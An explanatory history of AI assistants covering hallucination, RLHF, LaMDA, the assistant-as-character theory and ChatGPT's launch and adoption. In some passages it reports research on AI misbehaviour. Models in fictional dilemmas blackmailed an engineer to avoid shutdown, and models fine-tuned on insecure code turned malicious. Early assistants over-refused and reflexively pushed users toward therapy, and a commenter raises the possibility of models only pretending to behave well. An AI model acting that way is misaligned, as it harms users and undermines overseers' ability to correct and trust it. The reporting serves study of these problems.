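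This limit applies to calibrated base models, not to every possible system. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers, joined to a calculator and programmed to say "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Like the goat table, though, it would be much less useful.

*Innovation* (2026) notes a weakness in an earlier version of the theory, which defined a fact as anything in the distribution of training documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 version separates valid responses from errors directly, but still assumes the training text is free of errors.

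Post-training could teach a model to admit uncertainty, and it does reduce some errors, such as common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because most tests developers use to measure progress give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.05, compared with zero for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

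One proposal is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in each question's instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, while a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. A model that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1 point, from answering, so it should say it doesn't know.

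Unlike the account of pretraining, which rests on a proof, the account of post-training is an argument about incentives. To show that test scoring is the main cause, developers would have to change the scoring and see whether models hallucinate less. The argument also applies to models with search. Search can supply a birthday the model doesn't know, but if it finds nothing, the usual scoring still favors a guess.

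### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is the largest study of assistants answering questions about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Sourcing was seriously flawed in 31% of answers, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information, so the 45% is not a rate of false answers. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The results were somewhat better than in a BBC study earlier that year.

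Some of the web addresses that models cite do not work. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the addresses cited by ten systems from 2024 and 2025. They counted an address as invented if it did not work and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no record of it. By this measure, between 3% and 13% of addresses were invented, depending on the system, though some of these may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

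Two of the systems were research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. Together they invented 10.7% of the addresses they cited, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Google's agent accounts for the difference. It cited 113 addresses per question and invented 13.3% of them, while OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the models with ordinary search.

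When Rao and colleagues gave newer models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links in GPT-5.1's answers fell from 16% to 0.6%. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction. Even a working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

Tests from 2026 suggest that assistants have become better at rejecting false assumptions, which WebGPT usually accepted. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot caught the falsehood, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). *AI chatbots may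 be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false claims and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse, so the improvement does not extend to every product that writes answers from web pages.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes mixed results across 22 questions. The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old figures as current, gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, or changed their answers from one day to another. They did worse when Full Fact (2026) asked about fake images and false claims then circulating online. Several models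 repeated misinformation even after the charity had published corrections.

These studies measure different things, so their results cannot be combined into a single error rate. Developers of research agents built tests alongside their systems, but even for these agents, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds no benchmark that traces a claim from its citation to the cited passage and also checks the source's reliability. Existing tests cover only part of this process, such as whether the cited source supports the claim.

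## How did a text predictor come to act as an assistant?

An instruction-tuned model such as FLAN could translate a sentence or judge a film review. Its training did not determine how it should respond if the user then asked "Are you sure?", wanted to know who was answering, or requested help with a burglary. An assistant has to handle all of these consistently throughout a conversation. To do that, it needs a role as well as the ability to follow instructions. Researchers first gave models this role using only a prompt.

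### Fourteen invented conversations

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proposed building a general-purpose text assistant to study alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values. The paper came from Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded earlier that year. Most alignment research until then had dealt with specialized systems, isolated parts of the problem or theory. People can ask a general assistant anything, so they can find many more of the ways it goes wrong, and researchers can compare different methods on the same system.

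"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" called an AI aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant attempts the task, asks for missing details and redirects ill-informed requests, such as how to build a website in assembly language. An honest one gives accurate information and is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. It must also be honest about its own abilities, which is harder than imitating a modest expert. A harmless one avoids insults and discrimination, and politely refuses to help build a bomb.

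Askell and colleagues chose these criteria partly because they are easy to remember. They noted that honesty could be treated as part of the other two, since people value not being deceived. They also considered adding a fourth, "handleable", for an assistant that accepts correction and carries out instructions as intended. The criteria can conflict. An assistant cannot help one person build a bomb without endangering others, so whoever deploys it has to decide whose interests count.

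To create the role, two of the researchers wrote 14 conversations between a person and a polite, accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all. They put these before the user's message and had a base model write the assistant's next turn. This is the few-shot prompting used with GPT-3, but the examples specify a speaker instead of a task. The software stopped the model when it produced the label for the user's next turn, because a base model would otherwise go on to write that turn too.

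None of the 14 conversations in the prompt shows the assistant refusing a request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behavior. This suggests that they were imitating a general kind of speaker, not just the examples. One conversation worked almost as well as all 14. With the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, raters preferred the responses written after a single example in 47% of comparisons. But the raters may have missed some differences. They also saw little difference between the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models, which the researchers attributed to the raters' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly.

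### Training the prompt into the model

The models could take in 8,192 tokens, and the long prompt left only about 1,500 of them for everything else. Fine-tuning the model on the prompt's 14 conversations would free that space, but it teaches the model something different. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with counting. A model predicts 64 after a prompt that lists the numbers 1 to 63. Fine-tuning on the same list instead teaches it that documents tend to contain 1, 2, 3 and so on, so it does not predict 64 at the start of a new document. Similarly, fine-tuning on the conversations makes the model predict more documents like them, whereas the aim is for it to respond as if they were already in its prompt.

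Their solution, context distillation, trains a model without the prompt to make the same predictions as a model with it. If $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training, the loss for each next token $x$ is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_x p_0(x \mid C)\,\ln\frac{p_0(x \mid C)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

The formula leaves out the text before the token, which both models also take as input. Suppose only two words could come next, and the prompted model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20% while the unprompted one gives them 50% each. The loss is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19, and it falls to zero when the two models give the same probabilities.

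The researchers put the prompt in front of many texts, half from ordinary pretraining data and half from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They recorded the 52-billion-parameter model's 50 most likely tokens at each position, along with their probabilities, then trained models of every size to match those probabilities without the prompt. The distilled models did about as well as prompted ones on many tests, though people preferred the prompted versions about 53% of the time.

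Larger models gained more from the assistant role. On tests of writing short Python programs, the prompt lowered the smaller models' scores and raised those of the two largest. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt, but adding it reduced toxicity after offensive openings, especially in larger models. This is probably because larger models are better at working out from a few examples what kind of document they are in, while thousands of words of unrelated conversation just confuse small ones.

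A prompt can also make a model seem honest when it isn't. Askell and colleagues worried that a model would imitate honest-sounding people in its training data and falsely imply, for example, that it could book a flight. The models scored best for honesty on the researchers' own test questions, which the researchers found "a bit ironic" because the same models made things up in open conversation.

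### Helpfulness against harmlessness

The next step was to train the role with human feedback. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also from Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) started from the distilled model and trained it with preference comparisons and reinforcement learning, without the demonstrations that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT.

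Paid workers talked with the model and chose between two responses at every turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the better response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful responses, for instance by asking the model to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one, which was then treated as the worse response in training. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmless. Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, compared with 77% in OpenAI's earlier work on summaries.

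| Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several samples, usually 16, chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models retrained about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

Collecting the two kinds of data separately let the researchers measure the conflict between them. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness choices, and vice versa, which means that the two standards often favor opposite responses. In the bank robbery example, a detailed plan is the more helpful response and a refusal the more harmless one. Reward models trained on a mixture of both kinds of data learned to apply each standard where it belonged, and large ones did this better. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy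 on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest.

The conflict also appeared in the assistants' behavior. Many early versions told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the data. A flat refusal scores well as a reply to almost any provocation and is easier to learn than being helpful. Because workers always steered the conversation towards the more harmful response, the data also contained few examples of a good reply to someone with bad intentions, such as explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the person out of it. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

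The researchers retrained their models weekly to try to reduce over-optimization by showing the reward model better responses than it had seen before. For about five weeks, they had workers compare responses from their newest models, then trained new reward models and assistants. To check that the gain did not come just from having more data, they trained two assistants on equally large datasets, one containing only the earliest comparisons and the other an even mixture of all three kinds. Workers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture.

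RLHF lowered the scores of small models on standard tests. Except on trivia questions, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when given no worked examples and did about as well as before when given some. This looks better than InstructGPT's results, but the tests did not include translation or the reading questions that need arithmetic, where InstructGPT's scores had fallen. A programming model also improved after RLHF on conversations that contained almost no code, although giving the original model a good prompt helped slightly more.

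In a final comparison, Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose ideal assistant responses. Workers preferred the model's responses to the writers' about 57% of the time, compared with 51% for a version trained only for helpfulness. The researchers urged caution because many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions" and few resembled requests from someone who really needed help. The judges also came from the workforce whose preferences had been used to train the model. The model also kept stating that five is greater than seven when the researchers challenged it themselves.

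### LaMDA and the role of a mountain

Google developed a conversational model without reinforcement learning. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 137 billion parameters whose pretraining data included web pages and 1.12 billion public dialogs. Raters judged its responses one at a time instead of comparing them. They marked whether each response made sense, whether it was specific to the conversation, whether it was interesting and whether it broke any safety rule. The ratings for specificity and interest matter because dull replies usually make sense. A program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" had scored 70% for sensibleness.

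LaMDA learned to predict these ratings as well as to write replies. In use, it wrote several candidate replies and discarded those it rated as unsafe. It then ranked the rest by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

LaMDA's score for a reply was three times the probability that it was sensible, plus the probabilities that it was specific and interesting. With invented numbers, a bland reply with probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.1 scores 3.25. A witty reply that may not make sense, at 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, scores 3.0, and a sensible reply with some substance, at 0.85, 0.8 and 0.5, scores highest at 3.85. The researchers also rated 2.5 million turns of existing dialog and fine-tuned LaMDA on the 800,000 that passed. They used the ratings both to filter the model's output and to choose what it should imitate.

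LaMDA learned to check facts with a search system, a calculator and a translator before replying. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, it drafted a reply claiming that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibition. After two searches, it replaced the claim with a mention of her training in Japanese flower arrangement and included a link.

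One of its tests separates playing a role from being useful in it. Thoppilan and colleagues gave the model a single opening line in which it introduced itself as Mount Everest and invited questions. People then judged whether each reply was something the mountain might say and whether it was helpful:

| Model | In keeping with the role | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85% | 18% |
| After fine-tuning | 91% | 65% |

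The untuned model needed only a one-sentence prompt to play Mount Everest, but its answers were often unhelpful. When someone asked how tall it was, it replied that the person was "probably not worthy of such information yet". Fine-tuning made the model much more helpful but had little effect on how well it played the role. Even the tuned model sometimes referred to Everest in the third person, as most writers do.

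### Is the assistant a character?

A model that can play Mount Everest may also be playing a part when it acts as a helpful assistant. In *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) used this idea to criticize how developers had written the part. The 2021 prompt had models continue conversations with a kind of AI assistant that did not yet exist, and included little about what such an assistant would want or believe. Replies from Anthropic's 2022 model show how loosely the part was defined. Asked about same-sex marriage, the model replied that it was an AI assistant without personal opinions, but when a user suggested that advanced nations should civilize others, it answered "I totally disagree with that viewpoint".

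*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the theory. According to the theory, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, because predicting a novel or a forum discussion requires some grasp of what the people in it want. Post-training then selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, do not claim the idea is original and say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior it explains.

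The best evidence that training changes a model's estimate of who is speaking comes from its effects on unrelated tasks. Researchers have fine-tuned models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, and the models then expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This fits the theory because a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. It would be strange if training adjusted only a skill. The theory also predicts that the effect should disappear if the prompts ask for insecure code, because the model is then only following instructions, and experiments have confirmed this. Another study found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that controlled much of the bad behavior and was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters.

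Assistants also make claims that nobody would have trained them to make. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver an order in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. A model would naturally write this if it builds the Assistant mostly out of human characters.

Outside its usual dialogue format, a modern assistant model still behaves much like GPT-3. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that identifies a user's message. The model continued the text with closing brackets and software settings, as if the request were a line in a computer file.

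A second experiment fits the theory less well. The researchers wrote a user's message that offered one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and ended it just before the result. Heads meant a harmless dice problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances in such tests. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

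This bears on the main dispute, which is whether anything besides the character has goals. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and might one day take it off. A possibility between the two is that training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. A model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to choose whichever character held their attention, even if none of the characters had that aim.

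Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior without any character to build on, since programs have learned chess and Go from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer post-training could weaken their account, although they noticed no such change during 2025. The theory is also hard to refute, because a strange response can count either as a trait of the character or as a poor performance of it. For example, they plausibly attribute un-humanlike errors, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the model's limited skill at portraying the Assistant.

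A more serious objection for safety is that good behavior does not reveal which character the model has learned. A commenter on *the void* points out that many characters would behave well throughout training, including some that were only pretending.

### Writing the character down

If developers are creating a character, they can describe it in more detail than three adjectives allow. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, took a step in this direction by using human feedback for helpfulness and, for harmlessness, AI feedback based on a list of written principles. Companies later published much longer documents. OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in 2024, sets out how its models should behave, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how Claude should act and why. Outsiders can compare a model's behavior with such a document, but the developer still has to train the model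 to follow it.

Marks and colleagues see the constitution as an attempt to create a new kind of character. Fiction has many murderous computers but few AIs that are comfortable with being switched off or having no lasting memory. They therefore favor adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data, and cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of good or bad AI behavior to the pretraining data made the finished assistant correspondingly better or worse. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, agreed with nearly all of nostalgebraist's essay, but not with the idea that public discussion of future alignment problems has a substantial effect.

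Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested ways of training the assistant character. Their work followed a study in which models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of cases, according to a blog summary of the work (ice-ice-bear, 2026). Anthropic concluded that the behavior came from pretraining and that post-training had not suppressed it enough.

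Training a model on good responses worked better when the responses included the reasons for them. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses alone cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while adding ethical reasoning to the same responses cut it to 3%. Another dataset, in which the model advised users facing their own dilemmas, worked as well with 3 million tokens as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on test-like scenarios improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. So although every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail on this test, a low score on a known test is weak evidence of good character.

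Developers still have only limited control over the assistant's character. Anthropic's *persona vectors* describes shaping it as "more of an art than a science", because researchers understand little about where a model's traits come from. Researchers have found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and strengthening one makes the model show more of that trait.

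## Why did ChatGPT spread when its technology was already available?

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the interface that lets programmers connect their own software to OpenAI's models. Axios and Fortune (2022) covered the change the same day. Test versions had been available on the API for more than a year, according to OpenAI. Customers used the models, but they did not reach a mass audience. Ten months later the company launched ChatGPT, and more than a million people registered within five days.

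ChatGPT's creators did not think better technology explained its spread. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Leike said it was "not a fundamentally more capable model" than OpenAI's earlier ones. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led the project, said the models did not differ substantially on standard benchmarks. On why ChatGPT went viral, Leike said, "We don't know."

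### A side project

In a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman traced ChatGPT back to WebGPT. People usually have follow-up questions, and a system sometimes needs to clarify an ambiguous question, so the team decided that the next version should hold a conversation. They built it on GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3 that finished training in early 2022. At first it could browse the web, but the team put less emphasis on browsing because the model could already answer so much without it.

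At the time, OpenAI's reinforcement learning work focused mainly on instruction-following models for API customers. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the first versions tuned to follow instructions were so good that people "forgot about chat for a little while", Schulman said. But they were unreliable and sometimes produced "pretty unhinged outputs". The researchers eventually combined the instruction and chat data to get the benefits of both.

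OpenAI (2022) describes ChatGPT's training in its launch post. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue, mixed it with these conversations and fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on the combined data. The rest followed InstructGPT's procedure, except that trainers ranked alternative versions of chatbot messages picked at random from conversations. OpenAI repeated the process several times.

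The conversational format may have mattered more than it seems to. Schulman told Patel that completing a text "in a nice or helpful way" is poorly defined, which confused both the labelers and the model, whereas people had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave in a dialogue. He believes this gave the chat model a more coherent personality and made it better at recognizing its own limitations.

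OpenAI's launch post compared how InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that Columbus was "very excited to be here". ChatGPT replied that Columbus died in 1506, then described what such a visit would be like. OpenAI chose this example to advertise ChatGPT. In the same post, it acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded plausible, and usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking.

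### What was on the API before ChatGPT

Leike also told Heaven that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year before ChatGPT, which is only partly true of the models customers could use. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) describes how OpenAI made the main instruction-following models on the API. The last row comes from OpenAI's launch post.

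| Model | Base model | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised fine-tuning |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | RLHF |
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | Supervised fine-tuning on dialogue, then RLHF |

The GPT-3.5 base was code-davinci-002, which OpenAI released in 2022 for writing computer programs.

If this account is right, the InstructGPT models that customers received in January 2022 were trained without reinforcement learning, although OpenAI described RLHF as the core technique when it announced them. Those models were also based on GPT-3, so Leike's remark fits text-davinci-002 better.

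Schulman told Patel that OpenAI had released another instruction-following model trained with reinforcement learning, evidently text-davinci-003, "a little before ChatGPT". He thought adding a chat interface to it would have produced something fairly close to ChatGPT. The model was good at writing and poetry but worse at getting facts right and knowing its limits.

The base model and the training method were both old by OpenAI's standards, but customers had only just gained access to a model that combined them and could not easily have made one themselves. Schulman thought an outside developer able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have come close, but only by having people correct the model's own output over several rounds, not by training it once on human-written answers.

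### The decision to launch

According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the team considered releasing a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, but Schulman argued for keeping it general. About 50 friends and relatives of staff tried a prototype. Liam Fedus, one of the researchers, recalls that roughly 10% of the testers used it every day. Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

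Some staff wanted to wait for GPT-4 or a more polished product. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Schulman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to put AI in people's hands quickly. Altman also hoped to get ahead of competitors, according to Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*. In mid-November, Schulman decided to launch on November 30.

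This decision was easier because InstructGPT and similar models were already public. Schulman told Heaven that the team's biggest worry was ChatGPT's tendency to make things up, but they thought it was fit to release if it was more factual and safer than those models. Their limited tests suggested it was slightly better on both counts.

OpenAI's staff expected few users. The Verge reports that most guesses in an internal poll were between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and that colleagues dismissed a suggestion of one million as wildly optimistic. The Atlantic, quoted by Willison (2023), describes a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. Users in Japan overloaded the servers within hours of the launch.

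### Weighing the causes

Unlike earlier systems, ChatGPT combined a strong base model, preference training and a dialogue format with free access through a website that required no programming. It also arrived before its main rivals. No experiment isolated the effect of any one of these factors, but several similar systems lacked some of them.

A good base model with instruction tuning was not enough for wide adoption. GPT-3.5 had been available through the API as text-davinci-002 for months, but it reached the public only through products that developers built on it. That model lacked RLHF, a dialogue format and a free public website, so comparing it with ChatGPT can't show which of these mattered. The model most like ChatGPT, text-davinci-003, did have RLHF, but ChatGPT came out too soon after it for anyone to learn how far it would have spread.

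A chatbot alone did not attract much interest either. OpenAI had demonstrated one at Microsoft's Build conference earlier in 2022, which "generated virtually no buzz", according to The Verge. However, the audience was software developers, and watching a demonstration is different from asking the chatbot your own question.

Meta's BlenderBot 3 is a better test of whether free access explains ChatGPT's spread. In August 2022, Meta put this chatbot on a public website where people in the United States could talk to it for free, without programming. It never drew an audience like ChatGPT's, so a free website and a dialogue format were not enough. Meta used a different base model and training from ChatGPT's and limited the site to one country, so the comparison does not show which of these differences held BlenderBot 3 back.

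Schulman's description of other early chatbots suggests that ChatGPT spread partly because it was useful. He told Patel that Google's LaMDA was very good at chat, but that its published examples were mostly for fun, with the model playing a persona. It was "not so functional where it could help me refactor my code", meaning reorganize a program without changing what it does. Google had kept LaMDA from general release, so it could not reach a mass audience, and nobody knows how popular it would have been.

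Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, two weeks before ChatGPT. Meta took the public version down within days, after Galactica had produced false research. ChatGPT made things up too, so factual errors alone cannot explain why one failed and the other spread. People may have been less forgiving of Galactica because scientists need accurate references, whereas a user who asks ChatGPT for a poem does not. Galactica was also available too briefly to provide good evidence about public demand.

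The comparisons suggest that ChatGPT spread because it combined a model good enough for practical tasks with a free website where anyone could try it. Each of the earlier systems lacked one of these or, like Galactica, went offline before it could attract many users. Preference training probably contributed by making the model more useful, but the comparisons do not measure how much.

Dialogue let ChatGPT users correct a poor answer by replying, for example, that it was too long or had missed the point. Schulman told Heaven that users "can get to what they want by going back and forth". Benchmarks usually score only the first answer, so they don't measure this benefit. Suppose a model satisfies 60% of requests at the first attempt, and one correction fixes half of the failures. Users would then get what they want 80% of the time, although the model's benchmark score would be 60%.

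Sharing may help explain how a modest improvement led to such a large jump in use. Schulman remembers Twitter filling up with screenshots of ChatGPT in the days after the launch. Anyone who saw one could visit the site and soon post another. To use invented numbers, if every 100 users bring in 80 more, and those 80 bring in 64, growth stops at about 500 people. If every 100 bring in 120, growth continues until most interested people have joined. Making a product slightly easier to use and share could therefore bring in many more users.

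### The response from competitors

Google treated ChatGPT as a "code red" threat, according to The Verge, and released its own chatbot, Bard, in 2023. Microsoft, which had a multibillion-dollar deal with OpenAI, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. According to Briefly, the chatbot soon told a New York Times reporter to leave his spouse. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that factual errors mattered more for these products because people expect a search engine to be accurate.

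By April 2025, ChatGPT's rivals also had capable models and free websites. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports an estimate that ChatGPT still received more than ten times as many visitors as either Anthropic's Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. An early lead and a famous name probably helped it stay ahead, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also kept improving the product.

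### How many people use ChatGPT?

The most famous figure for ChatGPT's adoption is 100 million users in two months. Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one* reports that this figure came from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic. Analysts at the bank UBS wrote that they could not recall a consumer product growing faster. But a news report quoted by Willison cited two people with knowledge of OpenAI's figures, who put the total at just over 30 million users at about the same time. Willison trusts the lower number more because Similarweb bases its estimates partly on data from browser extensions.

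Later figures come from OpenAI, but they do not all count the same thing:

| Date | Users | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | Over 1 million | Registered users |
| About two months after launch | Over 30 million | Users, according to two insiders |
| About two months after launch | Over 100 million | Website visitors, estimated by Similarweb |
| November 2023 | Over 100 million | Weekly users who logged in |
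| November 2024 | Almost 350 million | Weekly users who logged in |
| End of July 2025 | Over 700 million | All weekly users |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Weekly users, exact method unclear |

The two early estimates could both be right, since many people may have looked at the website without becoming users. Even the lower estimate would mean extremely fast growth. Part of the apparent doubling between November 2024 and July 2025 may come from a change in what OpenAI counted, because the 2025 figure includes people who did not log in.

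OpenAI announced the 1.2 billion figure at its developer conference in September 2026. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that this may not mean 1.2 billion different people. Chatterji and colleagues explain in a footnote to their study that OpenAI counts logged-in users by email address and logged-out users by browser cookie. A person with two accounts therefore counts twice, as does someone who uses both a phone and a laptop without logging in. There is no reliable public estimate of the number of distinct people, and OpenAI may have changed its method since that study.

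On 31 July 2026, OpenAI announced that "our models" had reached more than a billion active users, according to CTV News. That wording may cover more than ChatGPT, and it does not specify weekly use. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports that the company had hoped to reach a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025.

Most ChatGPT users still don't pay. In December 2026, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reported over 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying users, or about one in twelve. This fits the idea that free access was important to ChatGPT's spread, though some free users might have paid if they had to.

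The later growth is less informative about the technology of November 2022. People who joined in the first few months sent somewhat fewer messages during 2023, and their use began to rise again in late 2024. Chatterji and colleagues attribute rising use among existing users to better models and to people gradually finding new things to do with them. The launch version explains why so many people started using ChatGPT, but many of them might have stopped if OpenAI had left it unchanged.

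### What do people use it for?

Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, studied one randomly chosen message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Software removed personal information, and a language model then sorted each message by topic and purpose, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No researcher read the messages. To check the method, the team compared the model's classifications with human ones on a public collection of chatbot conversations.

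The sample covers the free and individual paid plans but not business or education accounts. It also leaves out people who gave an age under 18, used ChatGPT without logging in, or refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. By mid-2025, these were the largest topics:

| Topic | Share of messages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | Tutoring, how-to advice, ideas |
| Writing | 24% | Editing, emails, translation |
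| Seeking information | 24% | Facts, products, recipes |
| Multimedia | Just over 7% | Making or analyzing images |
| Technical help | About 5% | Programming, calculation |

Unlike information, practical guidance is tailored to the user. For example, a request for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times seeks information, while a request for a training plan seeks practical guidance. Tutoring and teaching, one type of practical guidance, made up 10.2% of messages over the whole period. The true share may be higher because the study excluded the group most likely to be at school.

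In about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, for example by editing or translating it, rather than to write something new. The researchers also classified messages by what the user wanted. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, wanted ChatGPT to produce something in 40%, and expressed a thought or feeling in 11%. Among work-related messages, requests to produce something were the most common, at 56%.

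ChatGPT began with a much narrower group of users. In the first few months, about 80% of active users whose names suggested a gender had typically masculine names, but by June 2025 this had fallen to 48%. Use outside work also grew faster than use at work:

| Messages per day | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 213 million | 716 million |
| Not related to work | 238 million | 1,911 million |

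The share of messages related to work fell from 47% to 27%, although the number of such messages more than tripled. The share fell mainly because people who already used ChatGPT were increasingly using it for other things, rather than because new users joined.

These results support Schulman's decision to keep the product general. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages and writing for about a quarter, so neither a coding tool nor a writing tool would have covered most of what people came to use ChatGPT for. The evidence is not conclusive, because a company that sold only a writing tool would have attracted different users and improved the tool in different ways.

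People also used ChatGPT differently from how OpenAI's customers had used InstructGPT. In the InstructGPT comparison data, nearly half of customers' prompts asked for generated text, and only about an eighth were open questions. Requests for guidance or information made up more than half of ChatGPT use. The categories do not match exactly, but the difference suggests that many people went to ChatGPT for answers and advice, while developers had mainly wanted software that could write.

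ChatGPT can fairly be called "general-purpose" because people used it for requests ranging from recipes to data analysis, but some uses were much more common than others. Its popularity does not show that its answers were good. Someone may ask it about health because it is free and always available, and have no way to tell whether the advice is correct.

A 2025 analysis of online posts ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of AI assistants, but Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, and games and role play at 0.4%. They suspect that the posts were unrepresentative because the analyst collected them by hand from sites such as Reddit. At June 2025 volumes, 1.9% is still about 50 million messages a day.

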